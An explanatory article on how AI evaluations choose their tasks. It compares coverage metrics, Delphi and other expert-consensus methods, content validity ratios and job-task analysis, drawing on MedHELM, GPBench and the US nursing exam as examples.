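# Expert consensus methods for deciding which tasks an AI evaluation should cover

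## What it means for an evaluation to cover a field of work

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Many evaluations of language models are benchmarks. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a fixed dataset of tasks with a procedure for scoring them. People who read a benchmark's score usually want to know whether a model can do a broader kind of work, such as bookkeeping or helping on a hospital ward, so somebody has to decide which tasks will represent that work. Researchers in medicine, occupational psychology and labour statistics faced this problem long before AI evaluators, who have borrowed their methods. Most of these methods rely on the judgment of people who know the work.

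The choice of tasks can change what an evaluation concludes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave these two and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work and judged the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of the six met it. Someone who read only the index would learn which models lead, but not that they fall short of this employer's standard.

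On another selection of tasks, even the strongest models score below 20%. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable second with 16.4%. The gap is small, about six tasks if every task counts the same, but OpenAI kept the lead when Kan and colleagues dropped three fields and gave partial credit in two others.

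Such results differ partly because of task choice, but also because the tests grade by different standards and because chance has more effect when there are few tasks. An earlier round of Epoch's work test, in October, used 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In an average of 11 scores, a single task can move the result by nine points.

Task choice can change the order of two closely matched models, though there is reason to expect it to matter little. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), the index works because benchmark scores correlate highly, even across fields that look unrelated. If one general ability explained all the scores, almost any selection of tasks would rank the models alike. Epoch leaves open whether such an ability exists or whether developers put separate work into every field before each release.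 Either way, two close rivals can still differ from field to field when scores correlate across many models, weak and strong. Lee found such a case inside the index in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, where Fable scored 167. Enough extra weight on software engineering would have put Fable first.

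### Terms

A *task* is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as summarising a patient's chart before a visit. The *task universe* is all the tasks that the evaluators intend the score to describe. Evaluators cannot observe the whole universe, so they work from a *task inventory*, a written list meant to describe it. The inventory for the medical benchmark MedHELM, for example, contains 121 clinical tasks. *Coverage* is the share of the universe that the evaluation's tasks represent. To measure it, evaluators can count every group of tasks equally or by *weight*, the share of the score that a task or group of tasks receives.

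*Content validity* is the degree to which the tasks in a test represent the full set of tasks that people take the score to describe. It is one part of construct validity, the wider question of whether a score supports claims about the thing it should measure. The same test can have high content validity for one claim and low content validity for another, because the claims may cover different sets of tasks. For example, Epoch's tasks may represent Epoch's work quite well, but if a newspaper reports the result as news about office work in general, the same few tasks have to represent a much larger set.

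Coverage is easy to confuse with three other qualities of a test.

Choosing tasks for their difficulty can reduce an evaluation's coverage of a field. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) removed a basic chart-making task from the October round described in *We tried to automate Epoch* because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. This made the remaining set harder on average but reduced its coverage, since making charts is still part of the work at Epoch, even if AI now does some of it.

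A realistic test can still cover little of a field. Some benchmarks ask a model to write a correct database query from a plain-language request and a description of the database. This is a complete piece of real work, but a test made up entirely of such queries would cover only a small part of a data analyst's job.

The October round shows how much results can depend on the quality of scoring, even when the tasks stay fixed. The two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the items on the rubric, the marking list that Epoch would apply to an employee. Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it, so counting acceptable pieces of work would have given both models zero on the same tasks. Hong and colleagues add that the 65% may consist largely of the easier items, since models proposed promising research directions but struggled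 to turn them into workable experiments.

### Two ways to count coverage

To put a number on coverage, evaluators first sort the inventory into groups of similar tasks. A test touches a group if it contains at least one task from it. Then:

unweighted coverage = number of task groups touched ÷ number of all task groups

weighted coverage = sum of the weights of the task groups touched

The weights are those that a score over the whole inventory would use, and they add up to 100%. A family doctor's desk work is an example, with invented figures for the hours each kind of task takes.

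| Task group | Weight (share of hours) | In the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing notes after visits | 70% | No |
| Assigning billing codes | 10% | Yes |
| Writing referral letters | 10% | Yes |
| Reviewing test results | 5% | Yes |
| Writing sick notes | 5% | Yes |

The test includes tasks from four of the five groups, so its unweighted coverage is 4 ÷ 5 = 80%. Its weighted coverage is 10% + 10% + 5% + 5% = 30%. A test with only visit notes would have 20% unweighted coverage and 70% weighted coverage.

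A high score on a test with low weighted coverage leaves a model's score over the whole inventory uncertain. Suppose a model scores 90% in each of the four groups in the test, and the test's tasks are typical of their groups. If the model fails at every visit note, its score over the whole inventory is 0.30 × 90% = 27%. If it writes them all perfectly, the score is 27% + 70% = 97%. In general, with weighted coverage *C* and an average score *s* on the covered groups (using the same weights), the score for the whole inventory can lie anywhere between *C* × *s* and *C* × *s* + (1 − *C*). Narrowing that range requires information about the missing groups, which more tasks from the covered groups would not provide.

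Both figures depend on how the tasks are grouped, so they can change even when the test does not. If the visit notes are split into seven kinds, each taking 10% of the hours, unweighted coverage falls to 4 ÷ 11, or 36%, while weighted coverage stays at 30%. If visit notes and sick notes are instead merged into a single group called "clinical documents", both figures rise to 100%, because the test contains sick notes and so touches the merged group. A coverage percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the list of groups. It also helps to know how many test tasks represent each group, since one is enough for the group to count as covered.

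Evaluators must also choose how to average their results. McKinney and colleagues distinguish macro-averaging, which weights every category equally, from micro-averaging, which weights every case equally. The two averages differ when some categories have many more cases than others, and they recommend that studies report which one they used. Neither weighting necessarily matches the work being evaluated. For example, a category may have many cases only because they were easy to collect. They also warn that in benchmarks with many kinds of task, the overall score can hide variation between tasks, so a doctor might adopt a system that has an excellent average but cannot write visit notes.

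### How published benchmarks choose their tasks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest evidence on current practice. The review started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each.

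Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were for contested concepts, such as "harmlessness", which have many possible definitions or no clear one. This is an early obstacle to assessing coverage, because we can't calculate what share of something a benchmark covers if the whole is undefined. The definitions also described a composite of several abilities in 61.2% of cases, so a benchmark could measure some parts and miss others. Bean and colleagues recommend stating which aspects a benchmark leaves out and measuring the components separately.

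Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Tasks that researchers had constructed for the purpose, such as questions about what the speakers in a fictional conversation believe, appeared in 40.7% of the benchmarks, and 28.5% used only tasks of this kind. New items written by hand appeared in 43.3% of the benchmarks, data reused from existing benchmarks in 42.6%, and items generated with a language model in 31.2%. Many benchmarks mixed sources, but 7.7% took all their tasks from one earlier benchmark and so left out whatever it had left out.

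How authors chose items from those available matters most here. The most common approach, used at least in part by 55.2% of the benchmarks, was targeted sampling, in which authors define a space of tasks and deliberately choose items within it. Authors filtered a larger set by stated rules in 46.2%. Random sampling from a defined space appeared in 17.1%, or about 76 benchmarks, and was the only method in 7.0%. Convenience sampling, which means taking whatever dataset was at hand, was the only method in 12.3%. The review gives inconsistent figures for how many used convenience sampling at all, with 39.3% implied in one passage and 27.0% stated in another.

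Its example of the damage is a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator, so the examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with on paper. A benchmark that reuses the questions also reuses the easy numbers, so it cannot predict how a model will do with large numbers, which language models struggle with. The exam was a reasonable sample of what its examiners wanted to know about students, but it is a poor sample of the different universe of tasks that the benchmark is meant to cover.

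Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it should. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers independently read a random 46 of the articles, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those in specialist journals, where many tests of professional work appear. It still shows that in a large part of the academic literature, authors chose tasks by availability or by their own sense of the field. Random sampling does not prevent this, because a random sample reproduces the flaws of the list it is drawn from.

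### Where a task inventory comes from

Evaluators who want a better list have four main sources. They can ask a panel of subject-matter experts (people who do, supervise or teach the work), often through a Delphi study, which questions the panel anonymously over several rounds. They can carry out a job-task analysis, a systematic study that lists the tasks in one job and rates how frequent and important each is. They can take tasks from an occupational database such as O*NET, which contains the US Department of Labor's task statements and ratings for each occupation. Or they can read deployment logs, which record what users asked a working AI system to do.

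None of these sources, not even the logs, is a plain record of the facts against which the others can be checked. A panel's list depends on whom the organisers invited and what those people remember about their own work. A job study describes the workplaces the analyst visited, and the analyst decides where one task ends and the next begins. A national database uses one description for everybody in an occupation, whether they work in a village clinic or a teaching hospital, and it goes out of date between updates. Logs contain only what people thought worth giving to an AI system, which leaves out most of what they believed it would do badly. They also tend to contain pieces of tasks, since Epoch AI finds in its polling that people who use AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

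Even people describing their own jobs leave some tasks out. Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job* bases its test on the idea of picking actual work tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and checking again as it improves. Choosing regular tasks is sensible, but it excludes rare ones, such as correcting a serious error in published data, for which an employer may most need a competent person.

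Evaluators must also choose what the weights measure, and no record of work can settle that choice. The table above weighted the doctor's tasks by hours. Weighting them by the harm a mistake could do might give 45% to reviewing test results, 25% to visit notes, 20% to referral letters and 5% each to billing codes and sick notes. The weighted coverage of the same test would then be 75% instead of 30%.

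Evaluators disagree about this. Kan and colleagues say that OpenAI's GDPval and similar benchmarks choose fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, and they call this a mistake. They argue that the effects of AI are very uneven across the economy, that many tasks are not worth the price of the strongest models, and that a benchmark for those models should concentrate on the fields where they will matter most. GDPx therefore excludes government and real estate. That suits someone tracking the strongest models, but a labour ministry that wants to know how much of the country's work AI can do would need to include both fields.

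## How Delphi panels and other structured surveys decide what to include

The Delphi method, which consults experts by questionnaire instead of in a meeting, can be used to ask them which tasks an evaluation should include. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, gave three reasons to avoid face-to-face discussion. The member who talks most tends to sway the group, and psychologists had found no significant correlation between a member's influence and their competence on the problem. Irrelevant and repeated remarks obscure the useful ones. Group pressure also pushes people towards compromise. Dalkey and the mathematician Olaf Helmer had developed the method at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that advised the Air Force.

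### The origin of Delphi

In RAND's first Delphi study, in 1951, Helmer and Dalkey asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After further rounds of questionnaires, they ranged from 167 to about 360. The report stayed secret for ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then described the experiment in a journal article, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, and wrote that the method's purpose was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

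Nobody could check the bomb estimates, so RAND also tried the method on questions whose answers the researchers could look up in an almanac. Dalkey reports that opinions tended to converge, and that the median (the middle answer) moved towards the truth more often than not. In 1967, he compared Delphi with structured discussion. Ten graduate students, in two groups of five, answered twenty questions, half by each method. The Delphi answers were slightly more accurate, but the difference was significant on only one measure. They were more accurate in the second round than in the fourth, perhaps because the students were tired or had run out of new information.

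Another of these tests raised doubts about how much the feedback contributes. In it, 23 people answered in the usual way, while a control group of 11 reconsidered their answers without learning what anyone else had said. The control group's answers converged about as much on most questions and ended up just as accurate, so much of the effect seems to have come from reconsidering the answers.

All these tests used quantities with a known true value. There is no reference list of the tasks that belong in an evaluation, so organisers can see that a panel has converged but not whether it has moved towards the right answer.

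The aim of the method has also shifted. Dalkey did not try to make the experts agree, and he considered it normal for their opinions to still differ in the final round. Health researchers now use Delphi mainly to reach consensus, according to *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025), a review of 287 such studies.

### The steps of a Delphi study

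Suppose a team wants to decide which parts of a family doctor's desk work to put in an evaluation. A typical Delphi study would go like this:

1. The team chooses a panel. In the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, the median panel had 31 members in the first round and 26 in the last. About a quarter of the studies included patients or other people affected by the decision.
2. The panellists suggest tasks, and the team merges the duplicates into one list.
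3. Each panellist rates every task anonymously, often on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 9 (absolutely important).
4. The team tells the panellists how the group rated each task and how their own ratings compare. In the early version that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes, anyone outside the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers, had to defend or reconsider their answer.
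5. The panellists rate the tasks again and may change their minds. In RAND's prediction exercises, the spread of answers usually shrank from round to round, as Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports.
6. The team applies its consensus rule and keeps the tasks that pass.

Many teams change this procedure. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024) report in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* that a common change is to replace the panel's own suggestions with a list drawn from published research. This saves panellists work, but a task missing from the literature will also be missing from the study unless the questionnaire invites additions. Researchers call such versions "modified" Delphi studies, and 43% of the studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review used that label. Some researchers used it for bringing the panel together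 and others for keeping the panel apart, so readers can learn little about a study's method from the label alone.

The second step, turning dozens of written suggestions into a clean list, requires many small decisions about which suggestions mean the same thing. In 62% of the studies, the researchers did not report how they analysed written answers, so readers cannot check these decisions.

Panellists may have to rate tasks they have never done. RAND asked its respondents to rate their own competence or confidence. These self-ratings generally did not predict an individual's accuracy, but groups of the more confident respondents consistently did slightly better than the whole panel. A team could use such ratings to check whether panellists who know a task well rate it differently from the others.

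### What counts as consensus

A consensus rule turns a set of ratings into a decision about each task. In 81% of the 287 studies, the rule required a set percentage of the panel to agree. The median threshold was 75%, with a range of 40% to 100%. An earlier overview, *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, cites a review in which thresholds went as low as 20%.

The team has to decide which ratings count as agreement, as well as what percentage of the panel must agree. For example, 20 panellists might rate "writing referral letters" on a 9-point scale, with ten giving it 8 or 9, six giving it 7 and four giving it 5. If the rule requires 75% of the panel to choose 7, 8 or 9, the task passes with 80%. If it requires 70% to choose 8 or 9, the task fails with 50%, although the threshold is lower. Researchers have used both definitions of agreement.

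The length of the rating scale can also affect how many items reach consensus. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment by Lange and colleagues that compared scales of three, five and nine points, each with a 75% threshold for consensus. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, but the scales also differed in how many points counted as agreement. A team that sees the ratings first could therefore choose a rule that favors the list it wanted, so careful teams fix the rule beforehand.

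A rule can also stop a large group of panellists from outvoting a small one. *A Delphi Study to Strengthen Research-Methods Training in Undergraduate Psychology Programs* required at least 75% of each non-student group to rate an item as essential. For any group with fewer than 12 members, the organisers replaced this requirement with 75% of all non-student ratings combined, so that two or three people could not block an item. They then repeated the analysis requiring 75% in all four groups, including students, and the same items passed. A check like this takes little work and shows how much a published list depends on its consensus rule, which few readers could otherwise tell.

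### Methods in which the experts meet

The nominal group technique is a meeting with rules about who speaks when. As Logullo and colleagues describe it, each member first writes down ideas in silence. The members then take turns presenting one idea at a time until nobody has a new one. They ask each other for clarification, vote on the ideas or rank them, and discuss the result. A trained facilitator makes sure that everyone speaks. The method can produce a list in a single meeting, and members can find out what a proposed task means before they vote on it. In a Delphi study, panellists may read the same task description in different ways without anyone noticing. But members of a nominal group know who proposed what, and a group of nine, the recommended maximum, is too small to represent many specialties.

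The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method combines private ratings with a discussion. Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it in the 1980s to judge when a medical procedure is worth doing if trials do not settle the matter. The organisers review the evidence and write hypothetical cases that cover the circumstances a doctor might face. Working alone, 7 to 15 experts rate each case from 1 to 9, where 9 means that the benefits of the procedure outweigh the harms. They then meet, see a summary of the ratings, discuss the cases and rate them again. The organisers can add a round in which the experts rate whether the procedures they judged appropriate are also necessary. That distinction would be useful for an AI evaluation, since a panel may find a hundred tasks appropriate when the test has room for twenty. But evaluators would first have to define what makes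 a task appropriate, because the medical definition, which weighs benefits and harms to a patient, does not apply directly to tasks.

### Lawshe's content validity ratio

Percentage thresholds such as 75% are conventions. In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a measure that takes the size of the panel into account. Each expert marks an item as "essential", "useful but not essential" or "not necessary". If *n* of *N* experts choose "essential", then:

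content validity ratio = (*n* − *N*/2) ÷ (*N*/2)

The content validity ratio is −1 if no expert calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do and 1 if everyone does. With 12 experts, ten "essential" votes give (10 − 6) ÷ 6 = 0.67, and nine give (9 − 6) ÷ 6 = 0.50.

Lawshe decided which ratios were high enough by asking how often a vote would come out that high by chance. *Psychometric properties of the Amharic version of the Infant-Toddler Home Observation* gives his limit as 5%. "Chance" here means that each expert in effect tosses a coin between "essential" and anything else. With twelve experts, there are 4,096 possible outcomes. At least ten experts choose "essential" in 79 of them (1.9%), and at least nine do in 299 (7.3%). The panel therefore includes a task with ten votes but excludes one with nine, so a single expert's vote can decide whether an evaluation covers a task.

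Larger panels can accept a task with a smaller majority. *The doing, being, becoming, and belonging (DB3) scale* uses critical values that Ayre and Scally worked out for panels of up to 40. The following figures come from the same coin-toss calculation:

| Experts | "Essential" votes needed | Share of panel | Ratio | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 1.00 | 3.1% |
| 9 | 8 | 89% | 0.78 | 2.0% |
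| 12 | 10 | 83% | 0.67 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 0.50 | 2.1% |
| 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.30 | 4.0% |

*Development and validation of an Arabic questionnaire to assess psychosocial determinants* gives an example of the rule. Nine dietitians judged questions about eating habits, and the researchers dropped every question with a ratio below 0.778, meaning it got fewer than eight of the nine votes.

The statistical test makes the cut-off look more objective than it is. For one thing, it assumes that an expert answering at random would choose "essential" half the time, even though there are three possible answers. If each of the 12 experts picked one of the three at random, eight or more would choose "essential" only 1.9% of the time, so eight votes would be enough to pass the test.

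Small panels also reject many tasks that most of the profession would keep. Suppose three quarters of all family doctors consider a task essential, and a team picks 12 family doctors at random. If keeping the task requires at least ten "essential" votes, it has only a 39% chance of being kept. With a plain 75% threshold, which requires nine votes, the chance is 65%. A team that wants to avoid missing important tasks may therefore prefer the cruder 75% threshold or a larger panel.

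The ratio also applies only to items on the list. Researchers often average the ratios of the items they keep and call the result a content validity index. Dropping the weakest items raises the average, and a task that nobody thought of cannot lower it. A high index shows that the experts consider the listed tasks essential, but the list may still have large gaps.

### GPBench

*Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Delphi study used to design GPBench, a Chinese-language test of whether language models can serve as general practitioners. The panel had ten medical experts and two informatics experts, all of whom are also authors of the paper. They started from existing frameworks that describe what a good family doctor can do. After three rounds, they had settled on six areas of competence, divided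 into 14 indicators. Diagnosis received 40% of the weight, decision-making 30%, basic medical knowledge and health management 10% each, and health economics and medical ethics 5% each.

The panel excluded organisational management, leadership and teamwork because it wanted technical indicators suited to how clinics might use language models. That makes sense for a system that only gives medical advice, but Li and colleagues set out to learn whether models can fulfil the duties of a general practitioner. General practitioners share the care of their patients with nurses and other doctors, so a model could score highly on GPBench without being tested on that part of the job. The methods section gives neither a consensus rule nor the panel's ratings, so readers cannot tell whether the exclusion was unanimous or close.

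Most of the indicators are abilities, not tasks, so Li and colleagues built three tests with tasks that would show them. The first has 3,661 multiple-choice questions covering all 14 indicators. The second requires a diagnosis and treatment plan based on each of 70 real outpatient records. In the third, the model has up to ten turns to question a simulated patient based on one of the same records. Li and colleagues, not the Delphi panel, chose the illnesses. They used epidemiological data to pick eight common chronic diseases and ten common symptoms, with three or four cases of each.

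The outpatient cases could show only six of the 14 indicators. Multiplying each indicator's weight by the weight of its area gives the following:

| Indicator scored in the outpatient cases | Share of total weight |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis and differential diagnosis | 8% |
| Identifying complications | 8% |
| Recognising acute and critical conditions | 8% |
| Deciding on referrals | 8% |
| Choosing the best treatment plan | 10.5% |
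| Health education | 5% |
| Total | 47.5% |

The simulated patients also test medical history-taking, which carries another 8% of the weight. Only multiple-choice questions cover the remaining 44.5%, which includes all of ethics and health economics. The two tests that resemble a doctor's work therefore cover 55.5% of the competence model by the panel's weights.

The kinds of test gave different results. On the multiple-choice questions, the models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, generally beat the human doctors. On the outpatient cases, the best model only matched doctors with less than five years of experience, and the others did worse. No model reached 60 points out of 100 at questioning patients. The human benchmark is rough, with two doctors in each of three experience groups, but the contrast shows that whether a model appears to have mastered an indicator on a panel's list can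 depend on the task someone later picks to represent it. The clearest case is history taking, where OpenAI's o1-preview answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly but scored 55 when it had to question a patient.

### A Delphi study of educational values

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, used Delphi to build a test of a model's educational values, such as whether an AI tutor should let learners discover a rule for themselves. In the first round, a half-day workshop with ten experts led to a list of 48 principles in eight areas. In the second round, a panel of 23 rated each principle from 1 to 9. Autenrieth had decided in advance that consensus required at least 70% of the panel to choose 8 or 9 and an interquartile range no wider than one point.

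Of the 48 principles, 29 passed, including all seven on how people learn. None of the four on aesthetic and emotional experience passed, nor did any of the three on preparing learners for advanced AI. The principles on advanced AI had a median rating of 9, the highest possible, but failed because the other ratings were too spread out. A task can therefore fail a consensus rule even when at least half the panel gives it the top score.

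Seventeen of the 23 experts answered the third round, for which Autenrieth reworded six of the disputed principles and added concrete examples. Two more principles reached consensus, bringing the total to 31, but 87.8% of individual ratings did not change between the second and third rounds. The two additions may be partly due to the new wording or to the loss of the six experts who did not respond.

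The third round was more useful for finding out what the experts disagreed about. Autenrieth asked them to choose between an AI system that comforts a stressed learner itself and one that notices the stress and refers the learner to a person. One expert preferred direct support, eight preferred referral, and eight said both were important depending on the context. A low rating for "emotional support" in the second round could not have revealed this. Teams that choose tasks could likewise ask the panel about two specific versions of a disputed item before dropping it.

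The Delphi study shaped the principles and recorded how far experts agreed on them, but it did not filter them. All 48 went into the final test, including the 17 on which the experts never reached consensus. For each principle, Autenrieth wrote one scenario that follows it, one that contradicts it and one that is neutral. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then chose between every pair of the 144 scenarios, ten times per pair.

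Autenrieth kept the disputed principles in the test, and they produced the most interesting result. GPT-5.1 chose scenarios about aesthetic and emotional experience in 60% of comparisons, more than for any other area, although the experts had reached consensus on none of that area's four principles. A rule that kept only agreed principles would have removed the whole area. Including disputed principles works here because Autenrieth reports the agreed and disputed areas separately. If a test gives only one overall score, its designers have to either count a disputed task or leave it out.

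### MedHELM

MedHELM, the medical benchmark with 121 tasks, also relied on a panel, but Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians once and then revised the list themselves rather than running a Delphi study. They started from an earlier review of how researchers had tested language models in health care. With one clinician, they sorted its tasks into an initial list of 98, grouped into five categories and 21 subcategories. Such a list is likely to favour work that someone had already thought of giving to a language model.

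The survey went to 29 clinicians in 14 specialties, 26 of them at Stanford University. They first placed each subcategory in one of the five categories, and they matched 96.7% of subcategories to the intended category. This is good evidence that the categories are clear but no evidence that the list is complete, because clinicians can sort every item correctly without knowing what is missing. Some names also make the sorting easy. In the final version, for example, "Patient-Provider Messaging" belongs to "Patient Communication and Education".

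The clinicians then rated how comprehensive the list was, from 1 (it covers very few routine medical tasks) to 5 (it covers all of them). The average was 4.21. They also wrote 107 comments, which led Bedi and colleagues to refine the definitions and expand the list to 22 subcategories and 121 tasks, 23 more tasks than before. Inviting the clinicians to name missing tasks was evidently more informative than asking for a rating, since the list grew by almost a quarter after they had rated it as fairly complete.

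Both figures describe the 98-task draft. Bedi and colleagues report no second survey, so the 29 clinicians agreed on the draft's categories but never rated the expanded list of 121 tasks. A second round, as in a Delphi study, could have shown whether they accepted the additions and whether they still saw gaps.

The next step was to find a benchmark for each part of the list. The 2025 preprint has 35 benchmarks: 17 that already existed, 5 that Bedi and colleagues adapted from existing medical datasets, and 13 new ones. Each of the 22 subcategories has at least one benchmark, so unweighted coverage by subcategory is 100%. But 15 of the subcategories have only one. If each benchmark covered a single, different task, the 35 would cover 29% of the 121 tasks. The true figure depends on how many benchmarks combine several tasks and how many overlap, but it is unlikely to be near 100%. The version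 in *Nature Medicine* (January 2026) has 37 benchmarks, which would raise the figure to 31% on the same assumption.

A subcategory can count as covered even when some of its tasks are missing from the benchmarks. In the administration and workflow category, one of the four subcategories includes scheduling staff and managing inventory, equipment and facilities. It counts as covered, but none of the descriptions of the category's five benchmarks mentions staff scheduling or inventory. Three of the benchmarks are about referring patients to a hospice, a clinic or an ear, nose and throat specialist, one is about assigning billing codes, and one is about answering questions on clinical notes.

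The clinicians also did not decide how much each task should count. MedHELM's average score weights every benchmark equally, so clinical decision support, with ten benchmarks, makes up 29% of the preprint's score, and administration, with five, makes up 14%. These weights depend on how many datasets Bedi and colleagues could find or build. The survey had no questions about how often the clinicians do each task or how much harm a mistake would cause.

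## How job-task analysis turns a job into a test plan

In a job-task analysis, workers rate how often they do each task and how important it is, two questions missing from MedHELM's survey. Employers use the method to design hiring tests. Licensing bodies, which usually call it practice analysis, use it to decide what a nurse or an architect must be able to do before starting work. They use the ratings to draw up a test blueprint, a plan that sets how much of the test goes to each group of tasks.

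### The US nursing exam as an example

Registered nurses in the United States must pass the NCLEX-RN exam, which the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) prepares. NCSBN's *2024 RN Practice Analysis* (2025) describes how the council studied what newly licensed nurses do.

Such a study begins with people who know the job. According to Impara (1995), a committee often drafts the first list, sometimes after shadowing practitioners and interviewing others. NCSBN interviewed nursing leaders about changes in the profession, then set up a panel of ten nurses who were either new to the job or taught, supervised or worked with new nurses. It asked each panelist to collect activity logs from at least four new nurses. The panel used these logs, job descriptions, staff appraisals and earlier years' lists to write an inventory of 149 activities, such as "Perform emergency care procedures".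 The panel tried to keep the activities equally specific, which affects the weights because an activity split into three can collect three sets of ratings.

The panel worked within the categories of the existing test plan. That makes it easier to compare one study with the next, but new kinds of work that fit none of the old categories are easy to miss.

NCSBN then drew a random sample of 23,747 people who had recently passed the exam and sent each one of six questionnaires, each listing 24 or 25 activities. For each activity, the nurses reported how many times they had done it on their last day of work, from 0 to "5 times or more". They also rated its importance for patient safety from 1 to 5 and its relevance to clinical judgment from 1 to 4.

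The nurses returned 4,471 questionnaires, or 19.0% of those delivered. After NCSBN removed people who did not qualify, such as those working fewer than 20 hours a week, 3,897 responses remained (16.5%). NCSBN's return rate in 2005 was over 29%. To check for bias, it also surveyed nurses who had not responded. Their importance ratings were similar to those of the original respondents, though a few frequencies differed. The check covered only nurses who answered a later email, so it provides little evidence about those who never answer.

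Test developers next turn the ratings into a blueprint. In *Validating the Test Plan Specifications*, O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues (2019) examined the certification exam for American family doctors, which gave 13% of its content to respiratory problems, 12% to cardiovascular ones and 1% to the male reproductive system. The survey alone does not determine such figures, and Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025) stress in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* that developers still have to decide which parts of the job they can test in the exam's format.

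The last step is to document which part of the job each question tests. NCSBN's *Academic Progression FAQs* (2016) explains that every NCLEX question must link to a validated statement of a nursing activity or the knowledge behind it. A separate panel writes the knowledge statements, and thousands of educators, supervisors and new nurses rate them. AI evaluators could document the same kind of link with little effort. For MedHELM, these links would show exactly how many of the 121 tasks the benchmarks cover.

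Jobs change, so the analysis needs repeating. Margolis and colleagues suggest every seven to ten years, while NCSBN does it every three because American health care changes quickly.

### Workshops and critical incidents

A team without NCSBN's resources can draft an inventory in a workshop. *Practice Analysis* (Knapp and Knapp, 1995) describes a format called DACUM, short for "develop a curriculum". A facilitator with no experience of the profession, and so fewer preconceptions about it, leads 8 to 12 experts through a structured brainstorm. The experts name the job's general responsibilities and then the tasks each involves, concentrating on what people visibly do. They put the tasks in the order people learn them and keep working until everyone accepts the list, which typically has 8 to 12 responsibilities and 50 to 200 tasks. They finish by listing the knowledge, attitudes and tools the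 tasks require.

The list of tools helps evaluators decide what software and files to give the model, but the learning order is of little use for an AI evaluation. Knapp and Knapp's main reservations are that the process takes time and that only a few people supply the information, so they suggest surveying a larger group afterwards. The experts also have to agree face to face, which exposes them to the group pressure that Delphi was meant to avoid.

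People who list their tasks from memory tend to think of an ordinary day. In the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan published in 1954, analysts instead ask workers or supervisors to describe occasions when someone did the job especially well or badly, including the setting, what the person did and what happened as a result. Analysts usually need hundreds of these stories, from which they derive categories. A panel of experts sorts the stories into those categories.

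Suppose a family doctor recalls a worrying test result that went unread for three weeks because a receptionist had filed it under another patient with the same name. The story shows that the job includes checking that a result belongs to the right patient, a task few doctors would think to list. Knapp and Knapp cite a comparison in which collecting such stories produced better data than several other methods, including standard task analysis. But the technique is expensive, another team may collect quite different stories, and no number of stories is sure to cover a whole job. They therefore recommend it as a supplement to panels and surveys, which also seems the right role for it in an AI evaluation.

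Margolis and colleagues warn that an inventory of separate, observable tasks may also overlook the problem-solving that a job requires. They favour starting from the problems that professionals solve and the settings in which they solve them. In medicine, analysts might make a grid with settings, such as the emergency department, on one side and abilities, such as communication, on the other, and then put the tasks in the cells. Gaps are easier to see in a grid than in a list because they show up as empty cells.

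### Why the method became standard

Job analysis owes much of its status to American employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that employment tests must relate to the job. Four federal agencies then adopted common rules, published as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under these rules, which were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026, employers should base any study of a test's validity on a review of information about the job. The rules allow an employer to defend a test by its content to the extent that the test is "a representative sample of the content of the job".

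The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint publication of three American professional associations, make a similar point about licensing. O'Neill and colleagues quote them as saying that practice or job analyses "usually provide the basis for defining the test plan specifications".

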